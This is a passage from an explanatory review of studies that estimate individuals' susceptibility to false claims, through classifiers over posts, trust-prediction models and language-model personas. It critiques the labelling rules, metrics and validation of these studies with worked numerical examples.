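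Counting tweets that contain false claims can also misclassify people who debunk those claims as spreaders. In *SMSD*, Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026) studied 24,340 Twitter users who had discussed fact-checked claims about COVID-19. The older rule counted users as spreaders if more than half of their tweets contained false claims. The researchers instead had a language model label each tweet as supporting, denying, questioning or neutral, and counted users as spreaders if more than half of their non-neutral tweets were supporting. The number of spreaders fell from 8,420 to 5,795. The F1 score of CounterSpread, an earlier classifier, fell from 0.78 to 0.51, while that of the researchers' own classifier fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

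Part of that fall comes from the smaller number of spreaders, since even a program that flagged all 24,340 users would drop from 0.51 to 0.38. Still, a user's label, and so the apparent accuracy of any classifier, depends heavily on a rule the researchers chose. The new rule is odd too, since one supporting tweet among fifty neutral ones makes a person a spreader. It also relies on another model to judge each tweet's stance, and nobody asked the users what they had meant.

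### How *Decoding Susceptibility* calculates a score

*Decoding Susceptibility*, by Yanchen Liu, Mingyu Derek Ma and colleagues, treats belief in false claims about COVID-19 as a hidden influence on what people repost, and tries to infer that belief from their reposts. It gives each pairing of user and tweet its own score, so the same user can score high on a vaccine rumour and low on a rumour about lockdowns.

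The calculation starts with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. An existing language model called SBERT produces one for the false tweet, E(p), and one for each of the user's posts from the ten days before it. The average of these post embeddings is the user's embedding, E(u). If Ruth wrote two posts about drug companies and eight about her grandchildren in those ten days, her average mostly reflects the grandchildren and excludes a complaint she posted a month earlier.

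A small neural network, f, then takes both embeddings and returns the susceptibility score:

s(u, p) = f(E(u), E(p))

This network is the only part that learns. It cannot learn from beliefs, which the researchers did not have, so a second equation connects the score to reposting:

probability of reposting = σ(E(u) · E(p) × s(u, p))

The dot product E(u) · E(p) measures how similar the user's posts are to the tweet, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Liu and colleagues include the similarity because people have many reasons besides belief to share or not to share, such as personality, mood or fear of the consequences. The invented figures below illustrate the equation for Ruth, who posts about drug companies, and Carl, who posts about fishing.

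| User | Similarity to the tweet | Susceptibility score | Probability of reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 2 | 77% |
| Ruth | 0.6 | −2 | 23% |
| Carl | 0.1 | 2 | 55% |
| Carl | 0.1 | −2 | 45% |

Carl's probability stays near 50% whatever his score, so his reposting is weak evidence of what his score is. Ruth's probability depends heavily on her score, but the equation doesn't tie that score to belief. Once the similarity is fixed, the score is simply the number that makes the prediction match her behaviour. If Ruth retweets nearly everything she sees, a high score fits her behaviour just as well as it would if she believed the tweet. Similarity of subject is also a poor measure of other influences on reposting, such as mood, habit or fear of embarrassment.

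The network learns by reducing two penalties, or losses. The first, binary cross-entropy, punishes confident wrong predictions about reposting:

loss 1 = −[y × log(P) + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

Here P is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the user reposted the tweet and 0 if not. With a prediction of 77%, the loss is 0.26 if Ruth reposts and 1.46 if she does not.

The second, the triplet loss, compares three users' scores for the same tweet. It takes one user, a, a second, b, who made the same choice about the tweet, and a third, c, who made the opposite choice:

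loss 2 = max(0, (s_a − s_b)² − (s_a − s_c)² + 1)

Suppose Ruth and another user reposted and have scores of 2 and 1.5, while a third user did not repost and has a score of 1. The loss is 0.25 − 1 + 1 = 0.25. If the third user's score falls to 0.8, the loss reaches zero, because the scores now separate users who reposted from the one who did not by a wide enough margin. In the final version, the first loss, averaged over the three users, has a weight of 0.9 and the second has a weight of 0.1.

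Finally, the researchers rescale the scores to run from −100 for the lowest result to 100 for the highest. A score of 40 therefore doesn't mean a 40% probability, and 0 doesn't represent the average person. One extreme case can also shift everyone else's score.

### Guessing who saw a tweet

To learn from reposting, the network needs examples of people who saw a false tweet and retweeted it, and of people who saw it and did not. Twitter listed who had retweeted each tweet but not who had seen it. Liu and colleagues therefore assumed that a user had probably seen a tweet if the user followed its author and was active on Twitter at some time between ten days before the tweet and two days after. If such a user had not retweeted it, they recorded that the user had declined to share it.

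This produced 7,658 pairs of a user and a tweet: 3,811 in which the user reposted the tweet and 3,847 in which the user supposedly saw it but did not repost it. Some pairs in the second group must be mislabelled. If Ruth follows an account, posts on Monday and then stays offline until the following week, she never sees the tweet that the account posts on Thursday, but she still appears in the data as someone who resisted it. Other users in this group may have believed the tweet without reposting it, which is quite likely among people who chose to follow an account that spreads false claims.

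The network could also learn little about any one person, because most of the 6,908 users in the pairs appear only once. The paper counts 3,669 users among the reposts and 3,255 among the refusals, which add up to 6,924, so only 16 people can be in both groups. For everyone else, the network had no example of the same person reposting one false tweet and passing over another.

Of the 1,271 false tweets, 787 appear among the reposts and 1,028 among the refusals, so 544 appear in both. The other 727 were either only reposted or only refused. If pairs with the same tweet ended up in both the training data and the test data, the network could get many of them right by recognising the tweet, without using any information about the person. For these 727 tweets, the data also contained no real user who had made the opposite choice, which the triplet loss required, so the researchers picked one at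 random from the pairs for other tweets.

The model correctly predicted whether the user would repost the tweet in 78.11% of the pairs held out for testing (a tenth of the total), compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a model given only the tweet, so it is unclear how much of the 78.11% comes from the user's posts and how much from the tweet.

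### Judges who also guessed

Predicting reposts does not show that the score measures belief, so Liu and colleagues also tested it against human judgments. They showed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 110 random pairs of users, with five tweets from each user. Three workers judged each pair. They had to choose the user more likely to "believe, be influenced by, and propagate" false claims about COVID-19, even if neither seemed likely to, and could mark the choice as definite or probable. After dropping three ties, the researchers compared the majority's choices with their model's.

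| Method | Agreement with the judges | Pairs out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility model | 72.90% | 78 |
| Similarity between the user's posts and the false tweets | 63.55% | 68 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 62.62% | 67 |

The susceptibility model agreed with the judges on 11 more pairs than ChatGPT did. With so few pairs, chance could move the susceptibility model's 72.90% by about eight percentage points either way. The method in the middle row checks only whether a user writes about the same things as the false tweets. It did as well as ChatGPT, so the judges' choices must partly have followed the subject of the tweets. ChatGPT's figure comes from a 2023 model, and a current one might well agree with the judges more often.

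But this would show only that the model agrees with the judges, who were also guessing from tweets. Nobody asked the users what they believed. The judges agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.74 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), but they could share an impression and still be wrong. In the work of Peters and Matz, even Facebook friends matched users' own answers only weakly, and these judges were strangers with five tweets to go on.

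The model's agreement with the judges is weak evidence of its accuracy. Suppose the judges picked the truly more susceptible user in 70 of 100 pairs, and the model agreed with them in 73. The model could have been right in as many as 97 pairs if it disagreed with the judges only where they were wrong, or in as few as 43, which is worse than chance, if it shared all 30 of their mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely when the judges and the model rely on the same sort of evidence. For example, a user who angrily quotes vaccine rumours to refute them may look gullible both to a hurried worker and to a program that compares topics.

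Liu and colleagues defend the approach by pointing out that surveys are expensive, limited in size and open to biased answers. They also think that ironic reposts are rare. The problems with surveys are fair reasons to want a cheaper measure, but that measure still has to be compared with a survey at least once. A few hundred completed questionnaires would have been enough for a first comparison.

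A second kind of support has the same weakness. Users whose tweets scored higher on analytic thinking had lower susceptibility scores, with a correlation of −0.31, in line with earlier surveys. But LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, calculated the analytic thinking scores from the users' tweets. Both measures therefore come from people's writing, and the network may simply have given lower scores to formal prose. The political comparison is even weaker evidence. The average susceptibility score was −2.82 in Republican-leaning states and −3.66 in Democratic-leaning ones, a gap of 0.84 on a 200-point scale.

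In one of two examples in the paper's appendix, a user whose listed posts pass on news reports about coronavirus outbreaks and official failings received a score of 38.62 for a tweet warning that infections were still too high and that a second wave would come. The tweet is a commentator's forecast, hardly a false claim. The researchers take this as a sign that the model can also estimate susceptibility to content that is not false. If so, the score may be closer to a general readiness to accept or pass on material about COVID-19 than to a failure to tell true from false. Every post listed for the users in both examples is also a retweet, although the method is supposed to use people's original posts, so their embeddings may largely reflect other people's words.

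The paper itself recommends the model for finding trends and patterns and advises against treating its scores as "definitive individual susceptibility assessments".

### Trust in institutions and trust between users

Some systems score trust instead of susceptibility, but trust in institutions is very different from trust in relatives or strangers. Ruth distrusts drug companies, but she may trust her cousin Linda, who forwards her articles, and be wary of strangers. Her view of drug companies is directly relevant to a headline about toxic vaccines. Her trust in Linda matters only if Linda sends her the headline, and it would make a true article more believable too.

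Language models have some difficulty recognising which form of trust a post expresses. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) tested how well they identify 13 aspects of trust and distrust in Reddit discussions of generative AI. Without examples to learn from, nine models had average F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.55. GPT-5.2, the newest of them, scored 0.44. All nine reached at least 0.90 on one aspect, but none exceeded 0.25 on another. A "trust" score that averages such aspects could hide a model's very poor performance on some of them.

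A separate line of research studies trust between users, usually by looking at their relationships instead of their posts. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how far one user trusts another from ratings that users had already given each other. They used data from five networks. Software developers on Advogato rate each other's skill, PGP users vouch for each other's trustworthiness, and Epinions shoppers choose reviewers they find valuable. The other two are Bitcoin trading platforms, where ratings help people avoid fraud. For each pair of users, the model received a selection of nearby ratings and three solved examples, but nothing the users had written.

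The table compares the best language model on each network with graph neural networks, which are designed for this kind of data. The first three rows give the share of correct answers. The Bitcoin rows give macro F1 because distrust is rare on those platforms.

| Network | Language model, three examples | Graph network, three examples | Graph network, 80% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advogato | 0.673 | 0.518 | 0.744 |
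| PGP | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.872 |
| Epinions | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.881 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.678 | 0.496 | 0.682 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.609 | 0.493 | 0.590 |

With very few examples, the language models did much better than the specialised programs, and on three of the five networks they matched or nearly matched programs that had learned from thousands of ratings. That is useful for a new platform with few ratings. On Bitcoin-Alpha, however, even the best language model averaged only 59% accuracy across trusted and distrusted users, where guessing would give 50%.

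None of this establishes who believes false claims, because the ratings concern a person's code, identity, reviews or honesty in a trade, and no one in these networks judged a headline. Wang and colleagues treat trust as specific to its context. In one of their tests, a model is told how far one user trusts another in certain matters and must give the level for a new matter. The correct answer is always 0, which means distrust or no trust at all. By that rule, a developer's confidence in a colleague's programming does not indicate whether the developer would accept the colleague's opinion of vaccines.

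In *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media*, Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2021) proposed that platforms could use predicted trust between users to help limit false information. They tested their predictions on data from the review site Yelp by checking whether the predicted links improved recommendations. Links that help predict which restaurants a user will like may be little help in predicting whose medical claims that user accepts.

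### Posts and answers from the same people

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a current model to score people's susceptibility, or their trust in a source, from their posts and then compared the scores with what those people said they believed. Siddique and colleagues have people's posts but not their own reports of what they believed. *Belief-Sim* (2026) has such reports, from 318 people who judged three claims each and 409 who judged 100 each, but its predictions start from demographic details such as age and education. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compares models' output with people's own reports of belief and sharing in three surveys, but gives the models survey profiles instead of posts.

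*Predicting human trustfulness from Facebook language* (Zamani, Buffone and Schwartz, 2018) did make this kind of comparison, but for trust rather than susceptibility. It fitted a score to Facebook users' own answers to a questionnaire about trust. The score measures general confidence in unknown people and situations, which is not the same as accepting false claims and could even go with accepting true ones. The design would carry over to susceptibility if participants agreed to share their posts and also rated a set of true and false headlines. Linking the two sources is feasible, since Mosleh and colleagues joined survey answers to Twitter accounts in 2018, and *Less Than You Think* did the same with Facebook for the 2016 campaign.

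## Building a persona and asking it to judge claims

A language model can also answer in Ruth's place, as a persona. An invented prompt might read:

> You are a 61-year-old woman from a small town in Ohio. You drove a school bus until last year, you vote Republican, and you often complain online about drug companies. You see the headline "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins". How accurate is it? Answer with a number from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

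The model might reply with a 3. What that 3 means depends on choices that the prompt's writer made before asking.

### Choices at each step

The description can be as short as a single phrase, such as "You are an industrial worker", which Farr, Ng and colleagues (2025) used in *Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas*. Pratelli and Petrocchi instead supplied 30 answers from a personality questionnaire. The model fills in missing details from what it associates with the details given. Ruth's prompt, for example, does not mention her schooling, her religion or her own vaccinations, all of which could affect her answer.

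A prompt can present the same information as raw answers or as a summary. Ruth's personality could appear as 30 statements with her response to each, or as five trait scores. Raw answers keep details that a score averages away, but the model then has to infer her overall traits from them. Summaries of groups lose even more detail. If 35% of older Americans choose 3 on a ten-point survey question and the rest are spread over the other nine answers, a prompt that includes only the most common answer represents all of them as choosing 3.

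The wording of the question determines whether the model's answer is about belief, sharing or the facts. If the prompt describes a persona named Ruth but asks whether a headline about vaccines is accurate, the model may assess the headline itself instead of predicting Ruth's judgment. Asking whether Ruth would believe the headline makes the purpose clearer. A question about whether she would share it measures her willingness to share, which is different from belief.

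Researchers then convert the reply into a score. A language model's replies are partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so researchers need to ask only once. At higher settings they ask repeatedly and average the replies. If the model answers yes in seven runs out of ten, the estimate for Ruth is 0.7. That figure measures how often the model answers yes, and it is the chance that Ruth believes the headline only if someone has checked such figures against real people and found that they match.

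Some models don't even answer consistently. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues had four models rate each news item ten times under identical conditions. Agreement among the ten ratings, measured by kappa, was only about 0.25 for the open model LLaVa-1.6 but as high as 0.87 for another, Qwen2-VL. A single reply from LLaVa-1.6 would therefore be a poor guide even to that model's typical answer.

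Finally, researchers choose what to compare the replies with. A match with the facts shows that the model can check headlines, and a match with the average reader's answers shows that it can tell which headlines mislead people. The replies show that a persona represents Ruth only if they match her answers better than they match other people's.

### Personas made from a job or an outlook

Farr and colleagues are optimistic about very simple personas. They created eight, of which five had an occupation or stage of life (a soldier, a college student, a retired professional, an industrial worker and a financial analyst). The other three had what the paper calls a mental schema (a believer in many conspiracy theories, a person susceptible to such theories, and a standard news reader). As each persona, GPT-4 and the small model Llama 3.1 8B judged 2,132 headlines about subjects such as COVID-19,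 climate change and cancer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had already judged the same headlines and were right about 63% of the time.

The paper concludes that the personas align closely with people and can stand in for them. Six of GPT-4's eight personas were more accurate than the workers, and sharing ratings averaged over all personas broadly resembled the workers' ratings. If this is right, a researcher could cheaply identify headlines that are likely to mislead an average reader, without showing false claims to anyone.

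It provides much less evidence about individuals. The standard news reader persona agreed best with the workers, but it has almost no description and is close to a baseline with no persona. Giving the model a job or an outlook moved its answers further from the workers'. The other personas may still be accurate, because a soldier persona should resemble soldiers, and the workers were a general sample. Farr and colleagues acknowledge that a closer test would need people sorted into the same categories as the personas.

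Being more accurate than the workers is also a doubtful success, because a model that avoids people's mistakes cannot show who makes them. GPT-4's answers matched the facts more closely than they matched the workers' answers. When asked about sharing, the personas mostly chose ratings near the middle of the scale, while the workers spread theirs more evenly.

A persona's outlook changed its answers more than its occupation did. The conspiracy believer and the standard reader had an agreement score of only 0.33, whereas personas with different jobs gave very similar answers. But a prompt that describes someone as a believer in many conspiracy theories already contains most of what we are trying to estimate, and it is hard to know whether that description fits Ruth.

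### Personas made from a demographic group

Demographic groups are easier to assign. In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) compared people and personas from six of them: rural, urban, female, male, young and old. They used their framework, PANDORA, to study how arguments change judgments. The human participants judged claims after reading a language model's arguments for and against them, while the personas judged claims after reading arguments that people had posted online.

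For rumours from Twitter and Reddit, GPT-3.5's answers correlated with people's at 0.41. The correlation was far lower for two newer models, at 0.12 for Llama 3 70B and 0.03 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper reports that urban, young and male participants judged more accurately than rural, old and female ones, and that the personas showed the same pattern. On a second set of claims, all of them false, the personas showed no significant group differences. In the version published in 2026, the largest gap in accuracy between groups of personas is 15 percentage points.

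The comparison includes very few people. Two participants represented each group, with two more in a control condition without arguments, so a gap between rural and urban people could reflect differences between just four individuals. People and personas also received different arguments. The correlation of 0.41 pools all the claims, so it may come largely from people and the model rating the same rumours as convincing.

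The result for age is a good reason for caution. Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas cite research on older adults' vulnerability to support it, though their paper at one point lists the older group among the more accurate. Older people also judged headlines better in the much larger samples of Sultan and colleagues and of the web study that used the Misinformation Susceptibility Test. A model that treats age as a sign of gullibility could agree with two older participants and still misjudge Ruth.

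The researchers also had pairs of personas discuss each claim. Pairs from the same group usually gained less accuracy from model-written arguments than mixed pairs did, and lost more after human-written ones. The researchers liken this to an echo chamber, but no pairs of people took part, so the result is evidence about conversations between language models.

### The typical beliefs of a group and the person's own answers

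With only a demographic label, the model has to infer what the person believes. *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds beliefs to the persona. It sorts 126 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes, into seven dimensions that psychologists have linked to accepting false claims.

| Dimension | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Worldview and identity | How proud are you of your country? |
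| Trust in sources of knowledge | Is the world better or worse off because of science? |
| Cognitive style | Do you often have trouble deciding which moral rules to follow? |
| Conspiracy mentality | How many people in the media are corrupt? |
| Morals and values | Is it justifiable to claim benefits you are not entitled to? |
| Emotion | How satisfied are you with your life? |
| Mental shortcuts | How often do you get news from newspapers, television or radio? |

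Some of these questions are only loosely related to the dimension they are meant to measure. Ruth could be satisfied with her life and still be easily frightened by a headline about toxins, and listening to radio news is weak evidence that she relies on mental shortcuts.

The researchers did not have the participants' own answers to these questions, so they gave the model the most common answer in the participant's demographic group (a group prior). Each prompt used only one attribute, so Ruth would appear as a woman in one run, an older person in another, and a rural resident or someone with her level of education in others. A prompt could also include two of the participant's own judgments of other claims, which gave the model information about the individual. Seven models, mostly small open ones, then predicted whether the participant had judged a further claim true or false.

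One dataset, MIST, came from the 409 people who sorted 100 headlines in the first study of the Misinformation Susceptibility Test. The other, named PANDORA after the earlier framework, contained three judgments of rumours from each of 318 people. When the models had no information about the person, their average agreement with the participants was 88.9% on MIST and 56.8% on PANDORA. Agreement rose to 90.9% and 65.6% when they were given the person's demographic group and its typical beliefs. Adding only the demographic group made the predictions slightly worse, which supports the researchers' view that beliefs are more useful than demographic labels.

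The group's typical beliefs also worked better than the person's own past judgments. Two true-or-false answers provide very little information, especially if they concern unrelated subjects, so this result doesn't show that a group reveals more about Ruth than her own judgments can. Knowing that she rejected a rumour about a shooting and accepted one about a plane crash barely helps predict how she will judge a headline about vaccines. The effect of including these answers also varied by model. On PANDORA, the answers raised the agreement of two small models by about seven and eight points and lowered that of a third, DeepSeek-7B, from 52% to 41%.

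The reported gains are also probably inflated, because the researchers tried the seven dimensions one at a time and reported the one that scored best on the same data. Even if none of the dimensions had any effect, each score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, given one prediction for each of 318 people. If the seven scores varied independently, the best of them would then be about 3.6 points too high on average. The true inflation is probably smaller, since every run used the same people and claims. Choosing the dimension with half of the participants and testing it on the other half would have removed this inflation.

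It is not clear which dimension is best. Emotion and moral values are the strongest according to the paper's main text, but conspiracy mentality, cognitive style and trust do better in a breakdown in the appendix. The appendix also lists results for each model, and their averages over all seven models are as follows.

| Information in the prompt | MIST | PANDORA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 83.3% | 55.7% |
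| Demographic group | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| Person's own two judgments | 79.3% | 56.3% |
| Group's typical beliefs | 82.9% | 56.8% |
| Group's typical beliefs and own two judgments | 83.8% | 56.5% |
| Demographic group and its typical beliefs | 84.1% | 57.1% |

In these figures, the best persona gains 0.7 points on MIST and 1.5 on PANDORA, far less than the gains of 2 and 8.8 points in the main text. Selecting the best dimension may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the baselines also differ and no single model in the appendix reaches 65.6% on PANDORA.

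Using only each group's most common answer also exaggerates the differences between groups, so the persona of an older woman differs from other personas much more than older women differ from other people. The researchers measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups answer identically and 1 when their answers never overlap. Younger and older Americans differed by 0.04 when all their answers counted and by 0.25 when only the most common did; for men and women, the figures were 0.008 and 0.12, respectively. The researchers also tried prompts that listed the full spread of answers, but the results were less stable.

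### How much of the agreement comes from the claim

On MIST, the models matched 88.9% of participants' judgments without any information about the participants, and 90.9% with the best persona. Most of the agreement therefore depends on the claim rather than the persona, because the models and most participants correctly judge some headlines to be false.

The extra 20 matches are about a fifth of the 111 that the models had missed, which counts in favour of personas. The best persona on PANDORA also removed about a fifth of the misses, but it contained nothing specific to any individual. In the runs that used gender, every woman had the same description, so the model gave the same answer about a headline for all of them, apart from random variation. It could not rank Ruth above or below any other woman, and its between-person correlation among women would be zero.

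Predictions can also agree with most people's answers but fail to identify anyone susceptible, just as always guessing the most common race or social class can look accurate. If 10 of 100 people believe that officials manipulated the weather, a program that predicts disbelief for everyone is right 90 times but identifies none of the believers. An auditor should therefore check what share of believers the personas identified and how many other people they wrongly labelled as believers.

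Knowledge of the person should help most with claims that divide opinion. On PANDORA, however, the models' agreement with participants fell from 58% on the least divisive claims to 43% on the most divisive. On MIST, agreement did not decline steadily. Borah, Khan and colleagues point out that divided opinion makes any prediction harder. That is true of a forecast based only on the claim, but a persona that captured the individual could explain some of the division.

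The baseline figures may also be mislabelled. The appendix lists how often each model, without a persona, matched the facts and how often it matched the participants. These figures should differ because participants make mistakes, but they are identical to two decimal places for six of the seven models on PANDORA and five of the seven on MIST. The most likely explanation is that the same results appear under both names. If they measure agreement with the facts, then 88.9% mainly reflects the models' ability to recognise false headlines, and the gain from a persona is unknown.

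The highest scores are also hard to reconcile with how people answered. A persona that gives one answer per headline for a whole group can match at most the share of people who gave the majority answer. In the same first study, participants were right about 79% of the time on the 20 headlines in the final test. Yet Qwen2.5-14B matched 97.7% of the judgments on MIST with a group persona, which would require people in each group to agree almost unanimously on nearly every headline. That is possible only if the judgments that the researchers scored, about a third of the full set, were unusually easy.

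The two measures differ clearly for one model, Grok-4-Fast, which classified 97.7% of the MIST headlines correctly without a persona but matched only 87.2% of the participants' judgments. A model that classifies headlines more accurately is therefore not necessarily better at predicting people's judgments, and newer, more accurate models could do worse at this prediction unless the persona changes their answers.

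The agreement of up to 92% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different method. Besides describing a persona in the prompt, the researchers trained small additional networks, first on the survey answers of demographic groups and then on participants' judgments. Agreement was 92.4% for a new group of participants in a later study of the same test. Those participants judged headlines from the pool used in training, so the networks could have learned how people usually respond to each one. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a test on new claims. They also changed only the demographic attribute in some prompts to see how often the prediction flipped, which checks for stereotyping more than accuracy.

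### Personas matched to real personalities

Pratelli and Petrocchi's personas contain much more about the individual, since each of the 336 had one participant's own questionnaire answers. The researchers used two versions of these answers, one on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and one with more descriptive wording. They then compared how personality correlated with discernment in the participants and in the personas. The table gives the correlations for personas at a low temperature.

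| Trait | Participants | GPT-4o, agreement scale | GPT-4o, descriptive | GPT-3.5, agreement scale | GPT-3.5, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | −0.02 | −0.59 | −0.52 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

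Participants who were more open, agreeable or conscientious were better at telling true headlines from false ones. These were the three links that were statistically reliable in people, and GPT-4o reproduced the direction of all three when given personas built from the participants' answers. It had seen none of the participants' ratings, although it may have learned about such links from published research. GPT-3.5 reproduced none of the three reliably when the prompt used the agreement scale, so the result depends on both the model and the prompt's wording.

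The other two links were wrong. Neuroticism was almost unrelated to discernment in people but had a strong negative correlation with it in GPT-4o's personas. Extraversion was weakly negatively correlated with discernment in people and clearly positively correlated with it in the personas. All five of GPT-4o's correlations were about the same size, and in each the more socially desirable end of the trait went with better discernment. The personas' answers may therefore reflect one general assumption, that people with pleasant and stable personalities judge news well. Pratelli and Petrocchi suggest a related explanation, citing research in which language models tended to favour socially desirable traits.

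This error could add to the errors a model makes when it infers personality from posts. In the study by Peters and Matz, the models rated Facebook users as more neurotic than the users rated themselves. If a model overestimated Ruth's neuroticism in the same way and then built a persona from the result, GPT-4o might treat her as poor at judging news because of a trait that was exaggerated and irrelevant.

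Even the three correct links between traits and discernment are stronger in the personas than in people. Conscientiousness explained about 1% of the variance in discernment among participants (a correlation of 0.12, squared) but 32% among the personas. This is probably because the personas differ in too little besides their traits. People with identical questionnaire answers may still differ in education, politics and which stories they have already heard, whereas personas with identical answers receive the same prompt and give nearly the same ratings. The results for openness fit this explanation. When the researchers considered all five traits together, one extra point of openness went with 0.24 points more discernment in people and only 0.14 in GPT-4o's personas, yet the correlation between openness and discernment was larger in the personas.

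Pratelli and Petrocchi also summarise the match with cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of two sets of correlations and has a maximum of 1. For the three traits with reliable links in people, most versions of the personas scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Scores this high require only that the signs be right, since three equal positive correlations of any size would score 0.92. With all five traits included, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.70.

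The researchers checked whether giving the model a personality changed its ratings, and found significant differences for all 24 headlines on one of their two tests. Without a personality, the model gave only one rating per headline, so they added random noise to that rating to create a range of answers for comparison. The size of the difference therefore depends partly on how much noise they chose. The test also can't show whether the changes brought a persona's ratings closer to its participant's.

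Reproducing the average effect of a trait is much easier than predicting a person. The study had each participant's ratings, but it compared patterns across the whole group and did not compare each persona with its own participant. The correlations it reports among the traits let us calculate that the five trait scores together explain about 18% of the variance in participants' discernment. Even if a persona used those scores as well as the best linear formula, it would correlate with its participant's discernment at only about 0.42. The 30 separate answers might add something, but the prompt lacked most of what distinguishes one reader from another.

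### Personas that share news with pictures

Plebe and colleagues studied sharing instead of belief. They collected 500 political news items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half true and half false, each with its picture. Four models that can process images estimated how likely a social media user was to share each item, with and without the picture. The user had one of 25 profiles. Sixteen combined a sex, an age group, a race and a party, eight each represented a single personality trait, and one was blank. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as a decision to share and split neutral answers evenly between yes and no.

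Pictures increased sharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. These are relative increases, so a model that shared 200 of 1,000 false items without pictures would share about 229 with them. The effect varied widely between models. For false news, it was about 20% in GPT-4o-mini and 21% in Qwen2-VL, but only 5% in Claude-3-Haiku.

Whether a news item was true explained 12.4% of the variance in the personas' sharing decisions. Party and race explained 0.2% each, sex explained 0.1%, and age had no reliable effect. Some of the influence of truth may come from style, since the false items were often more emotional or controversial, but even then the content of the post mattered far more than the persona's demographics. However, Republican personas shared false news about as readily as true news, while Democratic personas favoured true news. This resembles the lower truth sensitivity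 of Republicans in the pooled experiments of Sultan and colleagues, although those experiments measured belief rather than sharing.

Personality had a larger effect. Personas described as psychopathic or narcissistic shared more, and neurotic ones shared less. The researchers gave each of these personas one dominant trait to show the extremes. Few real people are like that, so the results indicate how far a description can move a model's answers, but not how much an ordinary difference in personality would change what Ruth shares.

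Plebe and colleagues liken the effect of pictures to a human bias and estimate that the two are similar in size. However, the human experiments they cite measured whether pictures made claims seem more believable, whereas the models rated sharing, and no people rated the 500 news items. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* used three surveys in which people reported both belief and sharing, and the models' answers only partly matched theirs.

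## Checking the estimates against what the same people answered

A persona's answers can match people's answers in several ways, most of which require no information about the individual. Researchers compare the mix of answers in a group, the percentage of answers that agree, the pattern of one person's answers across many questions, or how people rank on the same question. Only the ranking shows whether a model's estimates distinguish more susceptible people from less susceptible ones.

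### Four measures of a match

Suppose Ruth, Dan and Carl rate the accuracy of three false headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 7 (very accurate). A program with no information about them predicts each headline's average rating for all three people.

| | Weather manipulation | Toxic vaccines | Stock price manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Dan | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Carl | 4 | 6 | 7 |
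| Prediction for everyone | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The program's results depend entirely on the measure.

| Measure | Question it answers | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Match of distributions | What mix of answers does the group give? | Poor, because everyone gets the same answer |
| Percentage agreement | How close is a typical prediction? | 0.74 out of 1 |
| Correlation across questions for one person | Which claims does this person find more convincing than others? | 0.90 on average |
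| Between-person correlation | Which people find this claim more convincing than others do? | 0 |

For ratings, agreement usually means 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. The program is off by 1.56 points on average and the scale is 6 points long, so its score is 1 − 1.56 ÷ 6 = 0.74. The correlations across questions are high (0.94 for Ruth, 0.76 for Dan and 1.00 for Carl) because nearly everyone finds the same headlines more convincing. But the program cannot put the three people in order on any headline, which researchers count as a correlation of 0. Low average error is therefore not evidence of individual prediction, as Di Cursi and colleagues also concluded from their personality questionnaires.

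A program can also get the mix of answers exactly right and still misjudge individuals. If it swapped Dan's and Carl's ratings, every headline would still have the correct set of ratings, but the most sceptical of the three would appear the most gullible.

Digital twins of real people show the same gap between measures. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Average accuracy across 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model, and correlations across questions within one person were medium to large. But most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

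The likely reason is that models can predict which questions people in general give high answers to. In the same dataset, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the models' and people's average answers to each question. Correcting the averages afterwards doesn't help tell people apart. When Zhang and Ma used a sample of real answers to correct each question's average, the differences in average trait scores largely disappeared, but the between-person correlations hardly changed.

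### Three surveys of belief and sharing

The most direct test of these estimates for false information is *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, which Eun Cheol Choi, Lindsay Young and Emilio Ferrara published in February 2026. They used three surveys in which people rated how much they believed false claims and how willing they were to share them. The 486 Americans surveyed in 2023 judged health claims (for example, that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals). The 377 Americans surveyed in 2025 judged climate claims (for example, that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity). The 708 South Koreans surveyed in 2020 judged political claims about the pandemic (for example, that the government caused a shortage by sending masks to China).

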